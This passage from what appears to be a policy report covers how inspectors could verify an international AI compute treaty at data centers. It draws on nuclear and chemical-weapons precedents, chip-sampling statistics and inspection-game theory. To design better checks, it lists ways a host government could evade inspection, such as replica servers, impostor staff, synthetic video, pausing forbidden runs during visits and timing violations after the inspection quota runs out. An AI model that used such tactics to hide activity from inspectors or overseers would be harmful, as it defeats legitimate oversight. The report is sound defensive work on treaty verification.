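Besides servicing the instruments, visiting inspectors can count chips, compare a building with its plans and question the staff. Much of this could follow a procedure from US export enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American limits on chip exports, needs to know whether chips sold abroad are still where the buyer said they would be. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how BIS or private auditors could check this, and suggest that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. They focus mainly on smuggling by companies. Under a compute treaty, the host government itself may be cheating, and it also issues the identity documents that inspectors would check on arrival.

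### From the notice to the report

Preparation starts when the host describes the building to the inspectorate, long before the first visit. The US nuclear regulator estimates that a fuel plant needs 360 hours to complete the IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* (2024). The IAEA begins examining a new plant's design before the builders pour any concrete, because finished walls and floors will hide some of the plant's features. In a data center, the features to record early would include cable ducts and the spaces under raised floors.

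The inspectorate then gives notice, and the host confirms that it will provide access. States approve individual IAEA inspectors in advance to avoid arguments at this stage. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company sends the inspectors its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, its shipping logs, and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany them. For short-notice inspections, the host would have to keep these records up to date at all times. Without a reliable inventory, inspectors might still notice that a building is far too small for the chips it supposedly houses, but they couldn't tell that 50 chips were missing.

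On arrival, the inspectors check that the people meeting them are the people on the list, to guard against impostors. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm during an inspection. The conspirators also allegedly put labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers to stand in for machines they had already shipped. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether the equipment works and to examine the labels for tampering.

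Next, the team walks through the building with the declared plans. It measures rooms, counts doors and checks whether the power and cooling match the declared number of chips. IAEA inspectors have wider access for this kind of check than for routine inspections, which are limited to agreed points. A compute treaty could make the same distinction, opening every room on some visits and only the chip halls on others.

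In the halls, the inspectors count the servers, open a random sample and compare the serial numbers with the inventory. They also test the inspectorate's own cameras, taps and meters, and examine any seals. Then they turn to the records. Wasil and colleagues propose that they read the chips' activity logs, if the chips keep them, and the records of large training runs. The host could falsify both, so inspectors should compare them with data from a source the host doesn't control. If the logs show an idle week but the inspectorate's meter shows 70 megawatts, the host has to explain the difference. It makes sense to leave interviews until this point, when the inspectors have specific questions.

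In Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, inspectors finish by writing a report that lists the chips they verified, any discrepancies and the proposed corrections, supported by photographs stamped with the time and place. The IAEA usually sends a state its statement of results within 60 days of an inspection. In that time, the example site with 100,000 chips could finish 20 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute inspectorate would therefore have to report missing chips the same day and write the full report later.

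### How many chips to check

Opening every server would take too long, so inspectors check a random sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing. A single random check lands on a chip that is present with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all do so with probability of about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of finding at least one gap ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The size of the site hardly affects how many checks inspectors need. If 1% of the chips are missing (*f* = 1%), a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip takes about 298 checks at a site with 100,000 chips and 294 at a site with 10,000. The number depends much more on how small a gap inspectors want to find, as the table shows for the larger site.

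| Missing chips | Share of the site | Checks for a 95% chance | Time the missing chips need for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 29 | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 | 1% | 298 | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1% | About 3,000 | 9.5 months |

If the next count is a month away and the treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors must be able to detect a gap of about 1,000 chips. They could miss a gap of 100 several times before those chips could complete a banned training run.

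The formula works only if the inspectors draw the sample from the declared inventory, as Scher and Thiergart propose. If they picked chips at random from the racks, they would never pick a missing one. Picking from the racks is useful for finding chips that are in the hall but not in the inventory.

A cheater would probably remove whole servers, so the team needs to sample servers rather than individual chips. With eight chips in each server, 298 chips fit in 38 servers, but if 1% of the servers are gone, checking 38 gives only a 32% chance of finding a gap. The team should therefore check about 300 servers. If two inspectors spend ten minutes on each one, five pairs can finish in ten hours.

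Inspectors also have to recognize a fake. If they spot only 80% of the dummies they open, they need 373 checks instead of 298. If they only read stickers, and the stickers are good copies, no sample is large enough. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then having a powered-on chip prove its identity with a secret key built into it. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips probably can't protect such keys from the most capable states. Inspectors could also use a cruder test, disconnecting the server from the network and giving it a demanding calculation that dummy boards can't do.

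An honest host's inventory can also list chips that are no longer on site. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips per year. At that rate, the example site would replace 450 a year. If each replaced chip stayed on the inventory for two weeks after leaving, about 17 would be missing on any given day, and a sample of 298 would include one of them on roughly one visit in twenty. Unless the host had declared the replacement before it knew about the visit, the inspectors couldn't tell whether its explanation was true.

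### What the host can do with the notice

The IAEA deals with this problem through *mailbox declarations*. The operator of a fuel plant, for example, might send daily figures on receipts, products and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox. The IAEA can then make a *short-notice random inspection* and compare the plant with what the operator declared before it knew about the inspection. A data center could likewise send a daily list of the chips in each hall and the chips under repair. A host with 1,000 chips hidden elsewhere would have to falsify the list every day, without knowing when inspectors would check it.

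The length of notice should depend on what the host could change before inspectors arrive. Under New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the host had roughly a day's notice. The treaty entered into force in February 2011, and the two states extended it for five years in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

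Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were *Type One* inspections, at bases for deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. The other eight were *Type Two* inspections, some of which confirmed that the other side had eliminated or converted weapons. The earlier START I treaty had allowed 28 short-notice inspections, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that each Type One inspection combined two kinds of START I inspection. At a missile base, the team chose one missile and counted its warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) describes the purpose as deterrence, which doesn't require a 95% chance of detecting a violation. If one missile in ten carried an undeclared warhead, ten checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one.

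The host knew a team was coming but not where it would go. The team leader named the site within four hours of landing, and the host had 24 hours to take the team there. Safety briefings and other preliminaries could last another hour. After that, nothing large enough to hold a missile or other treaty item could leave until the inspectors had checked or released it. Up to 25 hours could therefore pass between the naming of the site and the start of the search.

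With 25 hours' notice, a host could refill a server hall before inspectors arrived, though it could not hide a missile silo in that time. In the earlier example, a host has trucked 2,000 of its 10,000 chips, enough to fill 250 servers, to a warehouse. If the warehouse is nearby and ten crews each reinstall a server every half hour, the hall will be full again in twelve and a half hours. With two hours' notice, the crews could reinstall only 40 servers. About 17% of the chips would still be missing, and 17 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding a gap.

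Some nuclear facilities already have to admit inspectors within two hours. Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021 (SaO)* (2021) sets this limit for unannounced inspections. The English version counts from the inspectors' arrival, while the German counts from the announcement. A compute treaty should specify when the time limit starts, because a host that learns of the visit while the team is still traveling could otherwise gain several hours. The treaty should also require outgoing trucks to stop as soon as the inspectorate names the site.

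Two other New START rules would suit data centers. If fewer than half of a base's deployed land-based missiles were present, the team could choose another site or go home without using up one of its annual inspections. A similar rule would discourage a host from claiming that half its chips were away for repair. A team could also go straight from one site to another, so the host couldn't assume its other sites were safe from inspection once the team had arrived at one.

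The host could also temporarily exempt a base in exceptional circumstances, such as a military operation or a natural disaster. This rule is less suitable for data centers. The example site can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in only seven hours, so even a brief exemption could be long enough for a forbidden run.

Short notice makes it harder to hide missing chips or altered cables, but an operator could still pause a forbidden training run while the inspectors are at the gate.

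### Managed access in a working data hall

Under managed access, a host could shield its customers' data, its companies' models and the design of any chips it makes while inspectors check compliance with the treaty. The IAEA's standard agreement already requires inspectors to protect industrial secrets and disrupt nuclear plants as little as possible. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to confirm that no unauthorized training run is under way, but not enough to see exactly what the chips are doing.

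Before the first visit, the two sides would agree on what staff could hide from inspectors. Staff could switch off screens along the route and replace customers' names in the records with code numbers. Inspectors would see how many chips each job used and for how long, but not its data. They would leave their phones outside, and the host would examine their instruments, as New START hosts did at the airport. Under New START, only the host could take photographs, at the inspectors' request, and both sides kept copies. In a data hall, this rule would let staff cover a customer's label before photographing the rack.

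Proprietary hardware is harder to shield. Staff could cover a secret circuit board except for its serial number, but inspectors then could not see whether the board was a dummy. To check, they could choose a few covered boards at random and run a calculation on each that only a working chip of the declared speed could finish in time. The test would reveal the chip's speed, which the treaty would probably require the host to declare anyway, but very little about how its engineers achieved it.

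New START also let inspectors look inside a container or building only if it was large enough to hold a treaty item. This rule protects a lot of privacy on a missile base but would protect much less in a data center, because an AI chip on its circuit board fits in a briefcase. The parties to a compute treaty could set the limit at the size of a whole server and accept that inspectors might miss loose chips.

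The host will sometimes refuse to open a room. It could then offer inspectors another way to check what they need to know, such as a view from the doorway or a measurement of the room's power supply. An outright refusal should count against the host. The IAEA treats it as a possible anomaly when it is denied access it has a right to.

### Inspecting without traveling

On-site inspections take a lot of labor, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and suspicious cases. They propose live video as a cheaper alternative. The auditor either watches through fixed cameras or directs an employee who carries a camera through the building and opens whichever rack the auditor picks. Because software can now generate fake video in real time, auditors would control the encrypted link and ask for unscripted actions, such as holding up a code. They would also place fixed cameras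 in view of one another, so that anyone tampering with one would appear on another.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. BIS would name a few chips by serial number, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. The table gives their rating of each method and adds the method's main weakness against a host government.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Weakness against a host government |
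|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Working decoys and officials with false identities |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during setup | Synthetic video |
| Video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | Synthetic video or a staged hall |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | Chips sent from a hidden site in the same country |

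The rating for return requests is too high for a compute treaty, though it makes sense for export controls, where the main question is often whether a chip has left the country. A host could keep chips in a hidden data center a few hours' drive away and still return every requested chip on time. Return requests would also require the host to hand its chips to a rival government.

A treaty inspectorate should probably send people to count chips in person, since it would have far fewer places to check than an agency trying to track every exported chip. Video is better suited to small follow-up questions, such as whether the operator has replaced a broken label.

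### What visitors notice and miss

Inspectors can investigate things that nobody thought to monitor. If an engineer hears cooling pumps in a supposedly empty hall, they can ask the manager why the pumps are running, then ask a night-shift technician the same question. If the answers differ, the engineer can ask to see the hall. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews to help verify a wide range of claims, including claims about development practices, which power meters cannot check.

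New START is a poor model for interviews, because its inspectors could speak to base personnel only through the host's escorts. A technician is unlikely to report a forbidden run while a government official is listening. A compute treaty would need to let inspectors choose employees and interview them privately, though the host could still coach those employees or threaten their families.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the hardware tools treaty verification needs most are also the least mature. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for these tools, but only if the host agrees to a lot of it.

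Inspectors can miss activity that the host pauses during a visit, and they can also miss things right in front of them. Someone who has opened 250 identical servers will probably look less carefully at the next 50. A regular team also develops habits, and if it always starts in the same hall and seldom opens the top racks, the staff will learn where to put dummy servers. Choosing the servers by rolling dice in front of both sides, just before the team enters the hall, would make those habits much less useful to the host.

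## Stationing inspectors permanently at a site

A host can pause a forbidden training run until visiting inspectors leave, and one remedy is to station inspectors at the site permanently. The two main precedents are the plants that destroyed chemical weapons and a pair of missile factories, one American and one Soviet. Inspectors at those sites had a much easier task than inspectors at a data center would, because they were looking for large metal objects.

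### At the chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, required the eight states that declared stockpiles to destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply. The convention's Verification Annex, available online as the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, sets the rules for OPCW inspectors.

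The annex has different rules for storing weapons and destroying them. At a storage depot, the OPCW uses instruments and visits that the host cannot predict, normally with 48 hours' notice. At a destruction plant, the host must accept both instruments and inspectors on site, who have access for as long as destruction continues. The difference makes sense because a later count of the shells in a depot will show whether any are missing. Once a plant has destroyed the nerve agent, a later visitor can't tell what was in the shells, so inspectors have to check during destruction.

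Inspectors visit the plant at least 240 days before it opens. At least 60 days before opening, they get access to supervise the installation of their equipment and test it. The host must also describe where they will live and work.

When the plant is running, inspectors can follow each batch of weapons from the depot through destruction. At least four hours before a shipment leaves the depot, the host tells the team leader in writing what it contains. The inspectors check the shipment on arrival and can tag individual shells for sampling. They then verify the type and quantity of weapons going into the process, the process itself, what comes out of it, and the mutilation of the metal parts. They also monitor the analysis of samples during destruction. They use the plant's own operating data if the data meet their needs and have been authenticated. At the end of a phase, they check the inventory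 of remaining weapons.

Each kind of evidence covers a weakness in the others. Suppose a host fills shells with water and keeps the nerve agent. The number of shells will be right and the camera will show them all being crushed, so only a chemical sample will reveal the fraud. But samples from a few shells can't show that the host destroyed the rest, so somebody also has to count the shells.

This took a great deal of labor. NACWC's *Destruction*, a page from India's national authority for the convention, lists 2,053 inspections at 46 destruction plants and 236,150 inspector-days (an inspector-day is one inspector working for one day). That averages 115 inspector-days per inspection and about 14 years of one person's work per plant. By comparison, OPCW (2024) reports 196 inspections of ordinary chemical industry sites in 2023, which took about 11 inspector-days each.

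The teams could still be fairly small. In 2023, the last three destruction plants, all in the United States, required 2,572 inspector-days. That averages about seven inspectors at a time for all three plants combined over the full year, or about fourteen if nearly all the work came before the last weapon was destroyed in July. The instruments and plant records probably made such small teams possible.

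Inspection work declined as chemical weapons stockpiles shrank. In 2013, inspections took about 13,500 inspector-days, of which 10,738 (79%) were at chemical weapons sites (OPCW 2014). The total was 7,544 in 2017 and 5,397 in 2018, though these later figures leave out work in Syria (OPCW 2018; OPCW 2019).

The plant at Pueblo, Colorado, destroyed its last munition on June 22, 2023, and the one at Blue Grass, Kentucky, followed on July 7. That day, OPCW (2023) announced that it had verified the destruction of all 72,304 declared tonnes. It ended systematic verification at Pueblo and at two storage depots after inspectors confirmed the depots were empty. At Blue Grass, it continued to verify the disposal of leftover parts.

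The inspectors could leave because their job had a defined end, which came when the quantity destroyed equaled the quantity declared. But this test was reliable only if the declaration was complete. By the end of 2023, Syria had amended its declaration 19 times, adding a production facility and a substantial amount of munitions it had previously left out.

### At the gates of Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. The factory that had assembled the SS-20, at Votkinsk near the Ural Mountains, was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty permitted. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the official history of the inspections, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, the two missiles were hard to tell apart because they had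 similar first stages and traveled in canisters of similar size and weight. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage of the SS-25 was 20 centimeters longer. American inspectors had to find this difference inside a closed canister on a railcar.

The INF Treaty let each side keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could watch the gates and patrol the fence but could not enter the plant. The Soviet inspectors went to a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah, mainly to make the arrangement reciprocal. The plant had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II missile in June 1987, a year before the treaty took effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

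The inspection protocol, also on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, sets out what inspectors could do when a vehicle left:

| What was leaving | What inspectors could do |
|---|---|
| A vehicle too small or too light to hold a banned missile | Weigh and measure it, then let it go |
| A large vehicle that the host said held no missile | Look inside; the host had to show that any large container or covered object was harmless |
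| A vehicle that the host said held a permitted missile of similar size | Weigh and measure the canister, and scan its contents |
| The same, up to eight times a year | Have the canister opened and measure the missile's stages |

The missile stayed in its canister even when inspectors looked inside. The inspectors chose which canisters to open, so the host could never be sure that a hidden SS-20 would get past them. The protocol also allowed sensors at up to two other exits, and equipment for authenticating data.

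At first, only a duty officer and three inspectors monitored the Votkinsk gate on each shift, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Keeping four people there around the clock takes 672 hours of work a week, or 14 people each working four 12-hour shifts. The American team also included engineers, linguists, medical staff and chefs. At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week, fewer than three an hour. The Soviet inspectors began with a tape measure and a measuring rod because their equipment would not be ready for more than a year. This account of the first year comes from another chapter on the federation's website.

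The nurse Phyllis Sanders, who arrived at Votkinsk in 1991, described 30 people living on about two and a half acres. They had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave the compound, were often refused, and always had an escort when they went out.

The worst dispute was over CargoScan, the American X-ray system for measuring a missile's second stage inside its canister. Although the two governments had signed a detailed agreement on portal monitoring in December 1989, Soviet officials still objected to the system's safety and operating procedures. On March 1, 1990, they refused to let the Americans scan a missile on a railcar. The two sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building under American observation, but on March 9 the Soviet side announced that the railcar was leaving. The American commander protested and had the canister opened, and two more railcars left that day without a scan. The US secretary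 of state, James Baker, complained to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes, and the system was working by the end of the month, according to the history on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

The Americans had therefore been at the gate for almost 21 months before their most important instrument worked. During that time they could look inside a few canisters, but for the rest they had to rely largely on measurements from outside.

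### Why the residents left

INF monitoring ended at both plants on May 31, 2001, when the inspection rights expired, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which ran the American post. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk because START I, a later treaty on long-range missiles, had given them a separate right to monitor the plant from January 1995. Under START I they could no longer scan the canisters, but they recorded the unique identifier of each missile that left.

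Russia had a corresponding right at a plant in Promontory, Utah. It lapsed in April 2001, after the United States stopped making the missile in question. From June 2001, only the United States was monitoring a plant in the other country.

New START dropped permanent presence. *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, written before the U.S. Senate voted on the treaty, explains that the new treaty had no separate limit on mobile missiles, so counting them at the factory mattered less. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fueled missile left the plant, which gave the United States time to point a satellite at it. Russia had made clear years earlier that it would oppose monitoring at Votkinsk without a similar site in the United States, and neither the Bush nor the Obama administration insisted on monitoring Votkinsk.

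Critics thought this was a serious loss. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* ranks the removal of measures for verifying mobile missiles among the most significant changes from START I. Their concern was reasonable, because a satellite may miss an unannounced Russian missile that an inspector at the gate would probably see. The Senate committee called the earlier verification regimes an immense success and noted that the United States had watched Russian missile production for over 20 years. It still judged New START effectively verifiable, provided that the United States gave high priority to using the treaty's inspections and notifications, along with U.S. satellites and radars.

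New START also reduced the time that inspectors spent watching Russia eliminate old weapons. Under START I, they had to stay at elimination sites for up to several weeks a year to see the whole process. Under New START, they only had to check the result. This works for a missile because it stays in pieces after it has been cut up, but inspecting chips afterward would not reveal a training run, which leaves them unchanged.

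### A watch on the data center's doors

Resident inspectors at a data center could do much of what inspectors did at Votkinsk. They could watch the doors, compare each outgoing server with the host's notice, and record its serial number. START I monitors worked in a similar way without X-rays, and this approach would be useful if the host didn't want its circuit boards scanned.

A data center's doors would be harder to watch than a missile plant's. At Magna, the Soviet inspectors were looking for rocket stages at least 3.68 meters long (later 3.25 meters), so they had no reason to search cars. A server fits in a car, so inspectors at a data center would have to search every vehicle, and every bag too if they wanted to catch loose chips. They would also have to check deliveries, because undeclared chips could add to the site's computing power, whereas the INF inspectors were concerned only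 with what left the plant.

Even if inspectors monitored the doors perfectly, they would know only where the chips were, not how they were used. The example site with 100,000 chips could start and finish a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP within one inspector's 12-hour shift, then send the finished model out over fiber.

Stationing an inspector in a data hall would not help much by itself. At a chemical weapons plant, inspectors could see shells go in and scrap come out, and a sample could confirm what the shells had contained. Inspectors in a data hall have nothing comparable to watch, and even if they could see the computing job, they might not know whether it was forbidden. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

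### What the residents would add

Authenticated plant data and samples are the parts of the chemical weapons inspection system that transfer best to data centers. Their equivalents would be activity logs and a selection of jobs that auditors rerun on trusted hardware. Resident inspectors could choose these jobs without warning. For example, an inspector might pick a rack at three in the morning and have the operator preserve whatever its chips were doing. The host could not prepare for this as it could for a scheduled visit.

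Permanent stationing would work only if inspectors could enter the hall immediately. If they had to ask a day ahead, as the Americans did to leave their compound at Votkinsk, the host could pause a forbidden run as easily as it could before a periodic visit. But inspectors with immediate access to the hall would see much more of the host's business than inspectors at the gate. They might learn when a company was installing new hardware, or overhear its engineers discussing a model. A host that accepted inspectors at the gate might well refuse to let them into the hall.

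Network taps could collect better evidence about the computing than any number of inspectors in the data hall. Resident inspectors would be most useful when the taps were missing, broken or in dispute. At Votkinsk, American inspectors started work a month after the INF Treaty took effect, but their equipment took much longer. A compute treaty might well face the same delay, since some of the necessary taps are still in development, but inspectors could count chips and guard the doors from the first week.

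But they could not force the host to stop. The Americans watched the disputed railcar for eight days, and then it left. In eight days, the example site could complete two training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. The treaty would therefore need to specify which computing the host must suspend during a dispute.

### How many people, and for how long

Stationing 30 resident inspectors at a single data center, the maximum under the INF Treaty, would take 10,950 inspector-days a year, slightly more than the OPCW used for chemical weapons inspections at 68 sites in 2013. Leaving out travel, the same number of inspector-days would cover 365 three-day visits by teams of ten. Five resident inspectors would take only 1,825 inspector-days, but they could not keep even two people on duty around the clock without long working weeks, so they would have to rely on instruments at night.

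The inspecting side may also have to pay for housing. At Magna, an apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court cost $1.6 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history. This is small compared with the cost of a large data center. But unlike a plant that destroys chemical weapons, which eventually runs out of them, a data center can keep operating, so the expense could continue for as long as the treaty lasts.

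Recruitment could be difficult too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare the $80,000 to $130,000 a year that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn with the $500,000 to $3 million that a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn. This pay gap matters less for resident inspectors than for the specialists who interpret the logs, because most of the work at a data center's doors would not require an AI researcher, just as most of the work at Votkinsk did not require a missile designer. The specialists could work elsewhere and come when the residents found something odd. The residents could rotate, as the START I monitors did after 3, 6 or 18 weeks.

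The same paper proposes a system without permanently stationed inspectors. It would rely first on continuous data about electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and then on visits. In a database of 33 treaties, the researchers found that inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors that states sent to each other. This reflects what negotiators preferred, which may not be what worked best, but the preference is understandable for a treaty that covers hundreds of data centers.

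Reciprocity would be easier to arrange than it was at Votkinsk after 2001, because both the United States and China have large data centers that the other would want to watch. It could still cause trouble if each country insisted on the same number of resident posts, because the country with more data centers would have more of them without resident inspectors.

The case for resident inspectors is strongest at the start of a treaty, when they could hold the chip count steady until the monitoring instruments worked. They would also suit any agreement to dismantle surplus chips, because they could count the destroyed chips and leave when the total matched the declaration. The MIRI draft, which draws on the INF precedent, would go further and keep inspectors at working data centers. This is easiest to justify at the few sites large enough to complete a forbidden run in hours, provided that the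 inspectors have instruments that show what the chips are doing.

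## Deciding how many inspections to make and when

At sites without resident inspectors, the inspectorate has to decide how many visits to make each year and on which days, while the host watches those visits and chooses when to violate the treaty. Mathematicians call this an *inspection game*. They began studying such games in the 1960s for arms control and have since applied them to problems such as tax audits and fare dodging.

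### Why the dates should be random

If a lottery sets the inspection dates, the host has no pattern to learn. A host that knows the schedule can usually fit a 29-day training run between monthly visits, and a less regular calendar has the same weakness once the host learns it. Officials who choose the dates by hand will probably avoid holidays and seldom return two days in a row, and the host can learn those habits too.

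A host can exploit even a random inspection schedule if it can count the visits and tell when none are left. Suppose the inspectorate draws one random date in each calendar month to keep its workload even. If the inspectors come on the 9th, the host knows they won't return before the 1st of the next month, so it can safely complete one or more three-day runs.

### Dresher's game

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for the American research institute RAND Corporation, presents one of the earliest inspection games. In it, an inspector must spread a fixed number of inspections over a fixed period or a series of events.

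In the simplest version, there are *n* periods, and the inspectorate can visit in *m* of them. The host can violate the treaty in at most one period, and the inspectorate catches the violation if and only if it visits in that period. The inspectorate scores +1 if it catches a violation, −1 if it misses one and 0 if the host complies throughout. The host's score is the negative of the inspectorate's.

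Let V(*n*, *m*) be the inspectorate's average score when both sides play as well as they can. Two cases are easy. If there are at least as many visits as periods, the inspectorate can visit every time, so the host complies and V = 0. If there are periods left but no visits, the host violates safely and V = −1. In all other cases, the score depends on what both sides do in the first period:

| | Host complies for now | Host violates now |
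|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate visits | V(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) | +1 |
| Inspectorate stays away | V(*n* − 1, *m*) | −1 |

The inspectorate should visit with whatever probability *p* makes the two columns equally good for the host. If one column were better, the host would choose it, and the inspectorate could do better by changing *p*. The condition is:

*p* × V(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) + (1 − *p*) × V(*n* − 1, *m*) = *p* − (1 − *p*)

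Solving for *p* and substituting gives the recursion:

V(*n*, *m*) = [V(*n* − 1, *m*) + V(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)] ÷ [2 + V(*n* − 1, *m*) − V(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)]

With two periods and one visit, the inspectorate visits in the first period with probability *p*. If the host violates in the first period, the inspectorate scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average. If the host waits, then with probability *p* the inspectorate has already used its visit, and the host violates safely in the second period. Otherwise the inspectorate still has its visit and the host complies. The average score if the host waits is therefore −*p*. Setting 2*p* − 1 = −*p* gives *p* = 1/3, so V(2, 1) = −1/3.

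For larger games there is a closed form, which Dresher proved and von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended:

V(*n*, *m*) = −C(*n* − 1, *m*) ÷ [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)]

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. For two periods and one visit, this is −1 ÷ (1 + 2), the same −1/3. For a year of 12 monthly periods, the results are:

| Visits in the year | Value to the inspectorate | Best probability of visiting in the first month |
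|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | 8% |
| 3 | −0.55 | 22% |
| 6 | −0.18 | 41% |

An inspectorate that picked three of the 12 months at random would visit in January with a probability of 25%. The best strategy uses a slightly lower probability to save visits for later. Even so, there is a 55% chance that the inspectorate will have used all three visits before the last month begins. A patient host can wait to see whether this happens, violate without risk if it does and comply if it doesn't. This strategy earns the host 0.55 on average, which equals the inspectorate's loss in the table.

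### A year without a quota

A host gains a lot from being able to count inspections, so it would help not to fix their number. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomizing device. New START had a fixed quota of 18 inspections a year, so each side knew when the other had none left.

Suppose the inspectorate holds a draw every morning and visits a site with probability 12/365. That averages 12 visits a year, but yesterday's visit makes today's no less likely. The chance of catching a run while it is in progress is:

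1 − (1 − 12/365)^(days the run lasts)

A 29-day run has a 62% chance of overlapping with at least one visit, compared with almost no chance under a monthly schedule that the host knows. A three-day run has only about a 10% chance. The inspectorate would need to average 28 visits a year to catch 90% of 29-day runs, and 196 to catch 90% of three-day runs. Since 196 visits a year is more than one every two days, it could just as well station inspectors at the site.

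The lottery makes inspections harder to staff and manage. With an average of 12 inspections a year, the actual number would fall between 6 and 19 in about 19 years out of 20, so the inspectorate would need staff on call for the busy years. Its managers would also have to let a visit go ahead even if the last one was two days ago. If the host noticed that inspectors never came twice in a week, it could count on a week without inspection after each visit.

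### When the host would rather comply

An inspectorate does not have to catch every violation if the risk of exposure persuades the host to comply. Let *P* be the probability of catching a violation. Violating is a bad bet for the host when:

*P* × loss if caught > (1 − *P*) × gain if not caught

This is the *deterrence condition*. The loss must exceed the gain if *P* is 50%, and nine times the gain if *P* is 10%. The table applies the condition to the daily draw, using unrounded probabilities.

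| Average visits a year | Chance of catching a 29-day run | Chance of catching a 3-day run | Loss needed to deter a 3-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 62% | 10% | 9.5 times the gain |
| 28 | 90% | 21% | 3.7 times the gain |
| 52 | 99% | 37% | 1.7 times the gain |
| 196 | Over 99% | 90% | 0.1 times the gain |

In theory, a treaty can therefore make up for infrequent visits with heavier penalties. Penalties work less well when the host can count the visits, because no penalty deters a host that knows the inspectors have finished for the year. Heavier penalties still help indirectly, because a smaller chance of a visit is enough to deter the host early in the year, and the inspectorate can keep more visits for later. In von Stengel's general formula, if the host would lose ten times as much from being caught as it would gain from cheating undetected, its average gain against three visits in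 12 months falls from 0.55 to about 0.05. The required probability of a January visit falls from 22% to 9%.

Deterrence also depends on how quickly the host gains from a violation. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, assumes that a nuclear operator gains a fixed amount for every month its violation goes undetected and suffers a fixed loss when inspectors find it. The operator complies if the expected time to detection is shorter than the loss divided by the monthly gain. For example, if the loss equals eight months of gains, inspectors have to find the violation in less than eight months on average.

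In this model, an unannounced inspection may be no better than an announced one. Suppose that an inspection at the end of the year always finds any violation, and that inspectors can make one extra visit before then. If they announce a visit for the end of June, an operator that breaks a seal on January 1 has six months before they find it, and so does one that breaks it just after the June visit. If the operator can watch for the inspectors and plan around them, a random date does no better. The result holds because a broken seal stays broken. Announced visits would detect a training run only if evidence of it survived until the inspectors came.

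The best dates also depend on whether inspectors must meet a deadline or want to detect a violation as early as possible. Avenhaus and Krieger worked out both cases for a storage site where one extra visit could take place after three, six or nine months. To meet a three-month deadline, inspectors should give each date the same probability. To minimize the worst average delay, they should choose the three dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. That delay is 5.5 months, compared with 6 months under equal probabilities, so an inspectorate that can't agree on its aim loses little by using equal probabilities.

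### Announcing the odds

Under Dresher's scoring, the inspectorate does better when it catches a violation than when none occurs, even though a violation means that the treaty has failed. In 1966, the mathematician Michael Maschler changed the scoring and let the inspectorate announce the probability of a visit in advance, but not the date. The inspectorate would bind itself to the result of what he called a "roulette wheel".

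The two-period game shows why this helps. Suppose the inspectorate now loses 0.5 from a caught violation and still loses 1 from a missed one. If it doesn't commit to a probability of visiting, the host violates in the first period with probability 2/3, and the inspectorate's average loss is also 2/3. If it commits to visiting in the first period with probability 1/3, or very slightly more, the host's best choice is to comply in that period. The host still violates in the second period if the inspectorate has used its visit, but the average loss falls to 1/3.

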